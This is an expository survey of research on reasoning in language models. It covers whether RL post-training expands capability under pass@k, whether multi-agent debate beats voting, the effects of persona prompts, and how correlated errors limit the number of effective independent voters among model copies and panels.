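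According to *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026), any training method that rewards only final answers may in the worst case have to grade exponentially many answers before it improves much on the base model. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found a related limit in practice. Training on basic skills did not transfer strongly to a harder task that needed an additional skill, splitting a set of points into two groups.

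Results with tools are slightly more favourable to reinforcement learning. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), a trained agent and its base model did about equally well on one category of tasks with a single attempt, at 33% and 36%. Contrary to the usual pattern, the trained agent was ahead with 64 attempts, because it could solve a few tasks that the base model could not.

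### What many attempts can show about a limit

Yue and colleagues treat pass@k at large k as the boundary of what a model can do. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) object that pass@k eventually approaches 100% whenever the chance of success is above zero. One set of probability problems had only 30 different answers, and a base model reached 100% on it with 8,192 attempts. Picking one of the 30 answers at random each time would reach 100% in fewer attempts.

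They propose asking how many problems a model gets right at least some fixed share of the time. Write G(τ) for the fraction of problems on which at least a share τ of the attempts are right. Then

pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ G(τ) dτ, with τ running from 0 to 1.

The weight k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ is largest near zero, and for k = 256 the average τ under it is about 0.4%. So pass@256 mainly measures how many problems a model solves at least once in a few hundred attempts. On five kinds of unfamiliar mathematics problem, a base model solved 15% of the problems in at least a fifth of its attempts, and 1% in at least four fifths. After GRPO, these shares rose to 23% and 12%. By this measure, training extended what the model could do reliably, and the base model's lead at large k matters little.

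Dragoi and colleagues' objection is strongest for questions with few possible answers. It does not explain the programming results or the sound chains of reasoning that Yue and colleagues found by reading the models' outputs. Even a solution that appears once in a thousand attempts is useful if a checker can identify it. Someone who needs a dependable first answer therefore has reason to prefer a different model from someone who can run many attempts through a proof checker.

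Failure in 256 attempts is also weak evidence that a model cannot solve a problem. Cai and colleagues calculate that it shows, with 95% confidence, only that the chance of success per attempt is below about 1.2%. If that chance is 0.3%, a batch of 256 attempts has a 54% chance of containing at least one success. When two such batches are drawn from the same unchanged model, about half the time one will contain a success and the other will not.

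Lists of problems gained and lost through training contain some of this noise. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that after GRPO, a model with 1.5 billion weights newly solved 5.4% of problems and no longer solved 6.3%, averaged over five tests with 256 attempts per problem. Three of those tests have only 30 problems, so one problem changes the score on each of them by more than three percentage points. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) gives a statistical test of whether two pass@k curves really cross. It interprets a crossing as a sign that training has moved probability from some problems to others, not as an absolute ceiling on the base model.

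A language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so the base model could in principle write any solution that fits in its context window. However, the sampler often makes some solutions impossible. Yue and colleagues, like many others, sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability at each step, so a solution that needed a token outside that group could never appear.

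Suppose a solution requires twenty correct choices in a row, and the base model makes each one correctly half the time. It will succeed about once in a million attempts. If training raises the accuracy of each choice to 95%, the model will succeed about once in three attempts. A comparison that allows each model 256 attempts would almost certainly count the problem as one that only the trained model can solve, even though the base model already made each choice correctly half the time.

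## Do several prompted characters solve more than one?

In a vote, the model generates each attempt independently. If it could draw on the other attempts, it might correct a mistake or supply a missing step, as people do when they work through a problem together. A language model can produce such a discussion because the same weights can generate text for any number of characters.

### Two ways to stage a discussion

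All the characters can speak in one text. *Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models* (2023) called this Solo Performance Prompting and demonstrated it with GPT-4. A single prompt instructs the model to name the experts a task needs and then write their conversation. A character called the AI Assistant writes drafts, and the others give feedback. The conversation is one chain of thought with names in it. Each pass takes all the earlier lines as input, whichever character spoke them, so the network can compute no more with a conversation than with a monologue of the same length.

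A scaffold can also run separate copies of the model. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), each copy first answered the question alone. The scaffold then showed each copy the others' answers and asked it to revise its own. After a few rounds, the scaffold usually takes a vote.

Copies can write at the same time, which saves time but allows fewer sequential steps. Suppose five copies write 500 tokens each in each of three rounds. They write 7,500 tokens in total, but a chain of dependent steps can run through at most 1,500 of them, because copies cannot read one another within a round. If a single character wrote all 7,500 tokens, each could build on the ones before it. A debate is therefore at a disadvantage on problems with many dependent steps, and the copies have to make up for it by noticing things in each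 other's work.

### What a vote already achieves

Du and colleagues reported that debate beat both a single chain of thought and a model reviewing its own answer on six tasks, including choosing chess moves, and many other designs followed. But five copies debating for three rounds make fifteen calls to the model, and extra calls can help even if the copies never communicate, as earlier results with self-consistency had shown.

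Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of debate from the effect of voting. They ran five copies of a small open model on seven tests, covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, common sense and judgements of chatbot replies. For each question, they compared a vote on the copies' first answers with a vote on their answers after debate. The table shows averages over the seven tests.

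| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Five copies, vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five copies, vote after three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Five copies, vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Most of Qwen's deficit came from arithmetic, where voting alone scored 99% and two rounds of debate lowered the score to 76%. On medicine and common sense, debate matched voting or beat it by a few points. With a larger Qwen model and with GPT-4, the two methods scored almost the same.

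Debate's earlier advantage may have come partly from how programs extracted the answers. When Choi and colleagues used the 2023 method of extracting answers from free text, voting scored 67% on the school mathematics problems and debate scored 75%. When they required every copy to answer in a fixed format, voting scored 94% and debate 89%. The 2023 method had marked some right answers wrong, apparently more often when they were given before a debate.

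### Debate as an urn

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a simple mathematical model. Each agent's belief is a list of positive numbers, one for each possible answer. Let α be the number for the right answer and S the sum of the whole list. The agent answers correctly with probability p = α/S. After each round, it adds to each number the count of agents, itself included, who gave that answer. If N agents start with the same belief and all hear one another, and c of them answer correctly, the new probability is

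p′ = (α + c) / (S + N).

On average c equals Np, so the expected value of p′ is (Sp + Np)/(S + N), which is p. A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value is called a martingale. The same mathematics describes an urn from which someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour. The share of each colour changes at random but has no tendency to rise or fall.

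In an example with five agents and two possible answers, each agent starts with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one, so it is right 60% of the time. During discussion, each agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it. If four agents answer correctly in the first round, each agent's probability of being right rises to 7/10. If only two do, it falls to 5/10. Averaged over all possible outcomes, it stays at 60%. A majority vote is right about 68% of the time before the discussion and about 67% after one round. The vote gets slightly worse because the same chance results from the first round have now influenced all five agents.

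Agents in this model only count answers, so a sound proof influences them no more than a confident mistake does. The theorem therefore assumes much of what is in dispute, because a real model may recognise a good argument that it could not have produced, and discussion could then raise its accuracy. The theorem can also fail when agents don't all hear each other, for example when two of three agents hear only the third. When agents start with different beliefs, Choi and colleagues prove only that the group's pooled belief is a martingale, under further conditions.

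In their experiments, the copies' average accuracy changed little from the first round of debate to the fifth on most tests, which fits the theory. But Qwen's average on formal logic fell from 49% to 40%. On arithmetic, its copies averaged 81% when they answered alone and 54% in the first round of debate. The urn model does not predict a drop that large, so reading other answers seems to have made the copies less accurate on arithmetic.

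In theory, biasing the agents' updates towards the truth should help. In one version, an agent that had given the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. This raised Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds from about 71% to 83%, but it requires the answer key. Choi and colleagues also tried using the majority's answer in place of the key. Under one rule, agents who agreed with the majority kept their answers, which brought the average to 75%. Under another, every agent adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time, which brought it to 76%. Both results were still slightly below a vote with no debate.

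### When arguments change minds

The content of an argument should matter most where it is easy to check. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, knaves, who always lie, and spies, who may do either. In one puzzle, Rachel says that she and Violet have the same role, Violet says that Rachel is telling the truth, and Olivia says that exactly one of those two is truthful. Finding roles that fit all the statements can take a long search, but checking a proposal is much quicker. For example, if Rachel and Violet are knights, their statements are true and Olivia's is false.

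Three agents, usually running on different models, each assigned roles to the players on their own. They then discussed the players one at a time and could revise their proposals after each discussion. In puzzles with four players, a vote over the first proposals solved 17% and a vote over the final ones solved 69%. With eight players, the score rose from 3% to 36%. The agents also improved individually, from 35% to 77% on the four-player puzzles. In the urn model, individual agents could not improve on average.

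These striking gains do not show how much the exchange of arguments contributed. Wu and colleagues did not test agents that went through the players again without hearing the others, and a second pass alone would have added a lot of written reasoning. A stronger model, GPT-5, also broke ties in the final vote.

In their records of who changed position, an agent that began a round in a correct majority ended it correct more than 97% of the time. When the majority was wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself in 34% of cases, while the smaller Flash-Lite did so in only 4% in one team. These corrections were rare, but they had the strongest positive link with the final score. Showing agents each other's confidence or giving them a second round of discussion made no significant difference.

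A formula in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, helps reconcile these puzzles with the arithmetic results. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent becomes right with probability a and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b. The average accuracy then moves towards

p* = a / (a + b).

If a is 20% and b is 5%, p* is 80%. A team that starts at 35% improves and one that starts at 90% gets worse, even though the agents respond to each other in the same way. Debate can therefore help on hard puzzles and hurt on easy sums. The formula is only a rough guide, because in real debates the two probabilities depend on how many other agents agree.

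Some AI safety researchers propose using debate to help a person or a weaker model supervise more capable AI systems. Two systems would argue opposite sides of a question, and the person or weaker model would judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 arguing about little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges chose the right statement 41% of the time before the debate and 58% after it, but hearing from a single advocate did not help them.

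Results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 85% to 79%, which could be chance. The larger models all started at about 85% or higher, so they had less room to improve than the people did.

Carro and colleagues also gave some judges a false general belief about the topic in their prompts. With that belief, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right statement only 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it. The same weights were right 85% of the time without the false belief, so a debate in which one side argues for the right statement doesn't necessarily restore the missing knowledge.

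Discussing the case among themselves did not make human judges more accurate; their accuracy stayed at about 62–63%. On panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer 17% of the time, while judges in a wrong minority accepted the right answer 9% of the time. On panels drawn from five different models, the pattern reversed, with rates of 11% and 28%, and discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. Those panels also had varied personas, so the experiment does not separate the effect of different characters from that of different weights.

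### One character with the whole budget

A fair comparison lets the single character use as much computation as the group. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares one agent with five multi-agent designs under the same limit on thinking tokens, using questions that require combining several facts. In one design, a solver, a fact extractor, a sceptic and a second solver could each use up to a quarter of the tokens, and an aggregator wrote the final answer. The table shows average accuracy over four models and two sets of questions.

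| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Debate | Solver, sceptic and other roles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 36.3% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 38.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 42.3% |

With only 100 tokens, none of the systems could reason much. At 1,000 tokens the single agent clearly led, and at 10,000 the three systems were nearly equal. Results varied somewhat between models. On the harder set, with a limit of 5,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.0% with debate and 41.9% alone. The single agent scored 45.5% when it was prompted to compare different interpretations of the question before answering, which closed most of the gap without a second character.

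Tran and Kiela also use a theorem called the data processing inequality to argue that agents' messages cannot contain more information about the answer than the full context does, because agents write them from the context they have read. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that this does not settle which method works better in practice, because a real model cannot extract everything its context contains. For example, a chess position contains all the information needed to find the best move, but two players may still find that move more easily by talking.

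Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own test compared debate with voting, taking into account the tokens each used. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated for three rounds on 250 questions from a broad exam. They got 56.7% right using about 19,600 tokens, while a vote over 16 independent answers got 58.1% right using about 14,000. The debate made only 15 calls but used as many tokens as 22 independent answers, because the copies had to read each other's answers as well as write their own. Given the uncertainty in these results, debate could be better by at most 3.5 percentage points.

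*PACE* also reanalysed nine published studies. Groups of agents had beaten a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those they did not beat a set of independent samples, usually combined by a vote. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these numbers do not show how often debate works in general.

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion after comparing voting, self-revision, debate and mixture-of-agents at matched amounts of computation. In mixture-of-agents, copies of the model answer separately, and a further call combines their answers into one. With the best settings for each budget, the multi-agent methods were more efficient, and mixture-of-agents did best. Gains were largest on harder tasks, at about 9 percentage points with 15 to 20 times the computation of a single chain of thought.

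In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test, by contrast, mixture-of-agents scored 7 points below voting with the same amount of compute. The model's size may explain some of the gap, because combining five answers well requires judging which parts are right, and a model with 8 billion weights may be poor at that. The evidence against debate comes largely from small or older models and questions with short answers, so it doesn't show how much debate would help stronger models on harder work.

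### What an expert label changes

Many multi-agent designs give the characters professions. A persona prompt adds hardly any computation, so researchers can test its effect separately. Choi and colleagues tested it with a team of an assistant, a mathematician, a lawyer, an economist and a programmer. A vote among them scored 93.7% on school mathematics, compared with 94.0% for five copies without professions. On medical questions, a team that included a doctor and a psychologist scored 82.4%, compared with 79.4% without professions, a difference of eight questions out of 272.

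*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested single characters on 27 tasks with checkable answers, using nine open models. Naming a relevant expert in the prompt improved performance or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. The best case was Llama-3.1-70B, which improved on 37% of tasks when the prompt named a suitable subfield. But irrelevant details, such as the character's name or favourite colour, also changed the scores, lowering them by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. Comparing one expert prompt with no persona may therefore measure sensitivity to wording as much as expertise.

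On open questions, expert roles mostly change the kind of answer a model gives. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 questions with and without expert roles, and another model scored the answers out of 5. With the better of two methods for choosing a role, expert depth rose from 3.64 to 3.92, clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55, and accuracy barely changed (4.05 to 4.01). Roles helped most with requests for advice, especially in medicine and psychology, while the plain prompt did better for explanations of how something works.

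In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off in requests from real users. One user asked for Python code to predict sepsis in patients with brain or spinal cord injuries. Without a role, the model described a generic prediction program. When the words "as a data scientist" were added, its answer also included a warning that the large amounts of fluid normally given for sepsis can be dangerous after a brain injury. The warning must have come from knowledge already in the weights, since the added words contain no medical information.

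Expert depth rose by almost 20 percentage points of the scoring scale in the Qwen models that Ji and colleagues tested, but did not rise in Claude Sonnet 4.6. Strict compliance with instructions such as word limits fell by 17 to 30 points in all eight models. The answers also tended to contain more unsupported statistics and names of institutions, largely because they were more detailed. A team of experts may therefore produce richer material than a single assistant, but someone may still need to check it.

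### Divided evidence and useful dissent

Agents need to communicate when none of them has all the evidence. Suppose three agents each hold one random bit, and the question is whether the number of 1s is odd. Neither a single agent nor a pair sharing their bits can do better than guess. If each agent sends its bit to the others, all three can answer. Voting without messages would not give any agent the missing bits, however many times each one tried.

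Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested a more realistic version with five copies of Llama 3.1 8B choosing among four candidates. All five saw evidence that favoured the wrong candidate, and each also saw part of the evidence for the right one. After debating, they chose correctly 18% of the time, compared with 1% when they voted without exchanging messages and used nearly the same number of tokens. Debating helped, but 18% is below both the 25% expected from guessing and the 25% that the copies reached when their messages came from unrelated questions. All five copies mentioned all of their private evidence in only 6% of cases. A single copy that saw all the evidence chose correctly 93% of the time.

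When the evidence fits into one context, putting it there is the better choice for a model like this. Several agents may be more useful when the context is hard to read. Tran and Kiela replaced randomly chosen tokens in the context with random ones, and found that a team working in sequence outperformed the single agent once 70% of the tokens had been replaced. Deleting tokens or adding irrelevant sentences did not produce the same clear reversal.

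In open-ended work, where votes are hard to count, one character can read several drafts and combine them, and expert characters may contribute points that a general assistant would omit. There is little evidence yet on whether this works better than one character revising its own draft for the same length of time. Choi and colleagues tried debate on summaries of 30 news articles. After three rounds, the summaries overlapped with human-written ones about as much as those from the best single copy did.

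Dissent helped in Wu and colleagues' puzzles. Final accuracy was about 8 points higher, other things being equal, when the first proposals had no clear majority. A persona prompt can easily create a dissenter, but Carro and colleagues' judges with false beliefs show that such a character can be stubbornly wrong. The other characters need a way to tell when the dissenter is right, such as the rules of a logic puzzle or a program that tests code. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi added a checker to 80 Python tasks whose information was split among the agents. Relevant messages raised the score by 9 points over irrelevant ones, but with so few tasks the difference could be due to chance.

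## How far do characters run on the same weights share their errors?

A dissenting character is useful only if it is sometimes right where the others are wrong. Characters run on the same weights share the same training data, and in most designs they also read the same question and documents. If this leads them to the same mistakes, ten of them may agree on a wrong answer for a single reason, and their agreement is little more evidence than one character's answer.

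### Juries with common causes

The mathematics of voting over independent attempts goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 theorem about juries. If jurors err independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows.

Jurors who never speak to one another can still make the same mistakes, because they hear the same witnesses, share a language and ways of thinking, and may sit in the same hot and noisy room (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021). If one juror is wrong, it is more likely that a witness was misleading, and so that the other jurors are wrong too. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that in courtrooms and many expert panels, votes depend on the facts only through the evidence that everyone sees. If a camera recorded a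 man who merely looks like the defendant, adding jurors would make the verdict a more reliable report of what the recording seems to show, but not of who was there.

For characters run on one model, the weights are a further common cause, whatever roles their prompts assign.

Condorcet's two conditions, independence and better-than-even accuracy, are also hard to meet together. A model's attempts are independent only for a given question, and on some questions the model is usually wrong. Across all questions it may be right more than half the time, but then its attempts are not independent, because an error on one attempt suggests that the question is one the model usually gets wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem for human juries.

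### Effective voters

Error correlation measures how much more often two voters are wrong together than they would be by chance. If both have error rate e, it is

r = (P(both wrong) − e²) / (e(1 − e)).

Two characters that are each wrong on 20% of questions would both be wrong on 4% if their errors were independent. If they are both wrong on 12%, the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.08/0.16, or 0.5, and if they are always wrong together, r is 1.

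Now take K voters with error rate e and average correlation r. The share of them that is wrong varies from question to question. Its variance adds up K terms of e(1 − e), one for each voter, and K(K − 1) terms of r·e(1 − e), for the pairs, and divides the total by K²:

e(1 − e)[1 + (K − 1)r] / K.

For n independent voters the variance would be e(1 − e)/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent voters that the group is worth:

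n = K / (1 + (K − 1)r).

Three voters whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 count as 3/2.8, or about 1.07, independent voters. A hundred voters with a correlation of 0.5 count as 100/50.5, or about 2. If the correlation is r, the effective number of independent voters stays below 1/r however many are added. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives this limit for panels of AI judges whose errors are all equally correlated.

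*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) turns n into an approximate accuracy for a vote between two answers. If each voter is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability of about

Φ((p − ½) / √(p(1 − p)/n)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. With p = 0.6, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the accuracy of 101 voters from about 98% to about 61%, barely better than one voter.

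### Slips and misconceptions

The variance formula also separates two kinds of error. It is the same as

e(1 − e)[(1 − r)/K + r].

The term with K shrinks as the number of voters grows. It comes from random slips, such as a minus sign that a character drops on one attempt and keeps on the next. The other term, e(1 − e)r, doesn't depend on the number of voters. It comes from whatever makes a question easier or harder for all of them, including misconceptions stored in the weights.

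Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on four fifths of its questions and 10% of the time on the rest, where it has learned something false. One attempt is right 74% of the time on average. The correlation between attempts is about 0.53, so any number of them counts as at most 1.9 independent voters. A very large vote removes the occasional errors on the first group of questions and the occasional lucky answers on the second, so it gets the first group right and the second wrong, for a score of 80%.

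Correlation doesn't always set such a limit. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and another model is always right on half the questions and right 60% of the time on the other half. Its attempts have a correlation of 0.25 because they all tend to fail on the harder half, so by the formula they never count as more than four voters. Yet a large enough vote would get nearly every question right, since the model is above 50% on each one. In *Odds Law*, Aksu (2026) proves more generally that shared causes of error leave a vote with a permanent error rate exactly when they can push the voters below chance. A low number of effective voters is therefore a warning sign, but finding out how much a vote can still gain requires looking at the errors themselves.

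### A sceptic, an advocate and a domain expert

If taking different roles could keep characters on the same weights from sharing errors, the effect should appear with a sceptic and an advocate. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, ran a sceptic, an advocate and a domain expert on GPT-5.5 Chat. Each character read a claim and some evidence and decided whether the evidence supported the claim. The sceptic looked for contradictions and gaps, the advocate accepted paraphrases and direct inferences, and the expert checked names, quantities and coverage. They argued for two rounds, and fixed rules combined their verdicts.

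Ji used 1,950 examples, half supported and half not, from six datasets and ran each example with all six speaking orders. The table shows how strongly the characters' errors were correlated. The last column gives n, calculated by applying the formula to the average of the three correlations.

| What the characters checked | Sceptic and advocate | Sceptic and expert | Advocate and expert | Effective voters |
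| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four claims joined together (Composed) | 0.983 | 0.867 | 0.867 | 1.07 |
| Answers to questions (HaluEval) | 0.790 | 0.853 | 0.925 | 1.11 |
| Texts based on retrieved documents (RAGTruth) | 0.521 | 0.766 | 0.762 | 1.27 |
| Claims about subtly edited Wikipedia text (VitaminC) | 0.527 | 0.733 | 0.671 | 1.31 |
| Scientific claims (SciFact) | 0.375 | 0.532 | 0.888 | 1.37 |
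| Claims from Wikipedia articles (WiCE) | 0.288 | 0.405 | 0.927 | 1.44 |

The correlation was highest when four claims were joined together, because each role had much the same bias toward rejecting these combinations. A combination counted as supported only if all four claims were, and the panel rejected nearly everything, accepting only 3.8% of the supported combinations. If Ji calculated the correlations from the verdicts after discussion, some of the overlap may also come from the characters reading one another's arguments.

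On the Wikipedia and scientific claims, the sceptic did become fairly independent of the advocate, probably because their instructions were opposite. A character told to look for gaps will mostly err by rejecting supported claims, while one told to accept paraphrases will more often err by accepting unsupported ones. They therefore make mistakes on different examples, even though both know the same things. A single judge with a well-chosen standard of proof might do as well as the two together.

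The panel could make little use of the sceptic's independence, because under Ji's rules any two matching verdicts decided the case before the sceptic could use its veto. On the Wikipedia claims, the advocate and the expert had a correlation of 0.927, so together they usually outvoted the sceptic. The characters' stated confidence would have been little help in choosing between them, because verdicts given with a confidence of 0.9 or more were right about 58% of the time, and those between 0.6 and 0.7 about 63%.

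Ji also tested whether better instructions would help. A program used the panel's failures to rewrite the characters' prompts, producing seven alternatives to the original set. On 120 new examples, the original panel scored 53.3% and the best alternative 59.2%. The improvement came from seven examples that the original panel had declined to answer and the new one judged correctly. No other version solved anything that the best one missed, so a vote among the versions could not have beaten it. All eight versions were wrong on 49 of the 120 examples, and on 40 of those they rejected a claim that the evidence supported.

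The gain of 5.8 points could be due to chance, given so few examples and seven comparisons, although a second set of 120 examples gave a similar gain. Rewording the roles changed how readily the panel committed to an answer, but 49 failures persisted, which is more informative than the gain.

Roles can matter more on other tasks. In *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction*, Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026) had 31 characters decide which of two stories was more like a third. Eighteen were practitioners with a particular way of reading, such as a postcolonial critic or a psychoanalyst, and thirteen were lay people, such as a taxi driver or a pirate. The practitioners were slightly less accurate individually, but their errors were less correlated (0.388, compared with 0.461 among the lay people). When the characters voted across three models, the practitioners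 scored 76.0% and the lay people 75.3%.

That difference is one or two of the 200 questions. Voting made a larger difference. On Qwen3-14B, the characters averaged about 69% individually, and their combined vote scored 74.3%. But a vote over 31 attempts by a single character would probably have improved the score too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the roles. Judging the similarity of stories also takes some interpretation, so different readings are more likely to help there than in checking a fact.

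A role may hardly matter for a strong judge. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) told small open models to be strict, lenient, logical and so on while marking answers against a key. When Qwen3-14B gave quick verdicts, its accuracy varied by only 0.08 percentage points across six such roles. The accuracy of the weaker Llama-3.1-8B fell from 86.8% to 76.6% when it was told to be lenient, because the role made it accept wrong answers.

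### Agreement after a debate

Discussion also creates correlation, because characters that have read one another's answers may adopt them. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) measured this with three copies of the same model, repeating the experiment with Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. In the debate condition, the copies answered a question, then revised their answers for three rounds after reading one another's. To separate the effect of discussion from the effect of extra passes, a reflection condition had each copy revise its answer for the same number of rounds without seeing the others' answers.

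Debate was only slightly more accurate than a vote over the first answers. It raised the majority's accuracy by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen and Gemma, and by 0.5 points for Llama, which could be chance. All three copies agreed on a wrong answer more often after debate than after reflection, by 3.1 points for Qwen, 3.6 for Gemma and 7.4 for Llama.

These figures do not mean that debate made the groups less accurate, because a copy that joins a wrong majority does not change the group's answer. Debate does change how much a reader can infer from unanimity. But it also makes right answers unanimous, so the increase in wrong unanimity is not enough to work out how far to trust a unanimous group.

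Batra and colleagues also ran twelve-round debates and looked at questions on which the first answers had differed. By the end, 94% to 99% of the debating groups were unanimous, compared with about 36% of the reflecting groups. Three debating copies counted as only 1.02 to 1.07 effective voters, which corresponds to a correlation of at least 0.9, while three reflecting copies counted as 1.70 to 2.10.

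When two copies started with one answer and the third with another, groups that became unanimous within three rounds settled on the original majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. In those cases, the third copy's agreement adds no new evidence for the answer, because it comes from reading the other two.

Copies often changed their answers before writing any reasoning of their own. Batra and colleagues took copies that would later change their answer and made them answer immediately after reading the round's message. For Qwen, 65% already gave the new answer, compared with 22% under reflection. The other copies' arguments mattered as well as their answers, since a message containing only their reasoning moved Qwen about twice as much as one containing only their final answers. But because the same weights wrote and read these arguments, one based on a misconception may be as convincing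 to the copy that reads it as to the copy that wrote it.

### Does changing the weights help?

Models can share errors even when they don't share weights, so using models from different companies would not fully solve the problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. They checked how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong.

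| Question set | Models | Same wrong option when both are wrong | If models chose wrong options at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |

Part of the excess is unsurprising, because test writers choose tempting wrong options that people fall for too. On the Hugging Face set, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for pairs of models from the same developer and about 8 points higher for pairs with the same base architecture, after adjusting for other differences between the models. Both increases are modest next to the 42% average, so models with different developers and architectures still share many wrong answers.

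More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for developer, architecture and size where known. Models trained on similar text may be converging on the same answers, including wrong ones. Some of the agreement could also come from mistakes in the answer keys. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will appear to share an error, and such cases make up a larger part of a very accurate model's apparent errors.

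*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula for effective voters to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent voters. Adding more models with the same average correlation could never raise that number above about 2.6.

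Models from the same family were only slightly more alike (correlation of about 0.44) than models from different families (about 0.39). The most similar pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature had almost no effect. When the models reasoned in writing before answering, the correlation rose to 0.456.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% for nine independent voters with the same individual patterns of error. On four sets of questions, more elaborate ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between actual accuracy and that of independent voters. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. People disagree about some of these sentences, so the majority human answer may be debatable. But even where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.67 independent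 voters. Votes drawn at random from the human answers were equivalent to about twice as many independent voters as the models' votes.

Such a panel is more useful when no one knows which model is best. It did almost no better than the best single model, Qwen3-32B, which scored 71.8%, and on two similar tests the best model beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. But identifying the best model requires labelled questions. The nine models averaged about 67.5%, so a model picked at random would score, on average, about 4.5 points below the panel.

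*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern with 15 models. A vote among them scored 84.3%, while the best model scored 90.5%, and models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it looks, because 15 people guessing at random on four-option questions would include at least one right answer about 98.7% of the time. In Laddha and colleagues' study, the best three-model jury scored 89.61% and its best member scored 89.55%.

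Upravitelev and colleagues' story experiment lets us compare adding characters with adding weights directly. The 31 characters scored 74.5% when they voted on Gemma, 74.3% on Qwen and 60.8% on GPT-OSS, and all 93 votes together scored 75.8%. Including GPT-OSS's weaker votes did not pull the combined score below Gemma's, so its errors must have differed somewhat from the others'. But adding the two other models to Gemma gained only 1.3 percentage points. The sceptic and advocate in Ji's Wikipedia test were less alike (correlation 0.288) than the average pair of different models in Kohli's study. The tasks are too different for a precise comparison, but new weights evidently do not guarantee more independence than a sharply different role.

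### Different evidence and a different kind of arbiter

Characters can also read different evidence, as in the split-evidence experiments with debating copies. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), three classifiers ran on one model to identify which speakers at city council meetings were members of the public. They received different inputs, such as different examples or stretches of the meeting, and made partly different mistakes. Their vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any classifier alone. Voting presumably helped despite the shared weights because many of the mistakes came from what a classifier had or had not seen. Different excerpts would have helped much less if all three had misunderstood what counts as a member of the public.

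Another remedy is to let something other than a language model decide when the majority is wrong. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 each took a different role and debated 1,754 questions. The debates ended in a two-to-one split on 686 questions, and the lone dissenter was right on 175 of those, about a quarter.

He and colleagues then trained a set of decision trees to recognise those cases from 22 features of the debate, such as who had changed position and how often the others had endorsed an argument. The trees overturned the majority correctly 39 times and wrongly 9 times, which raised overall accuracy by 1.71 percentage points. When GPT-4o read the same debates and decided instead, it overturned the majority correctly 70 times but wrongly 94 times, which lowered accuracy by 1.37 points.

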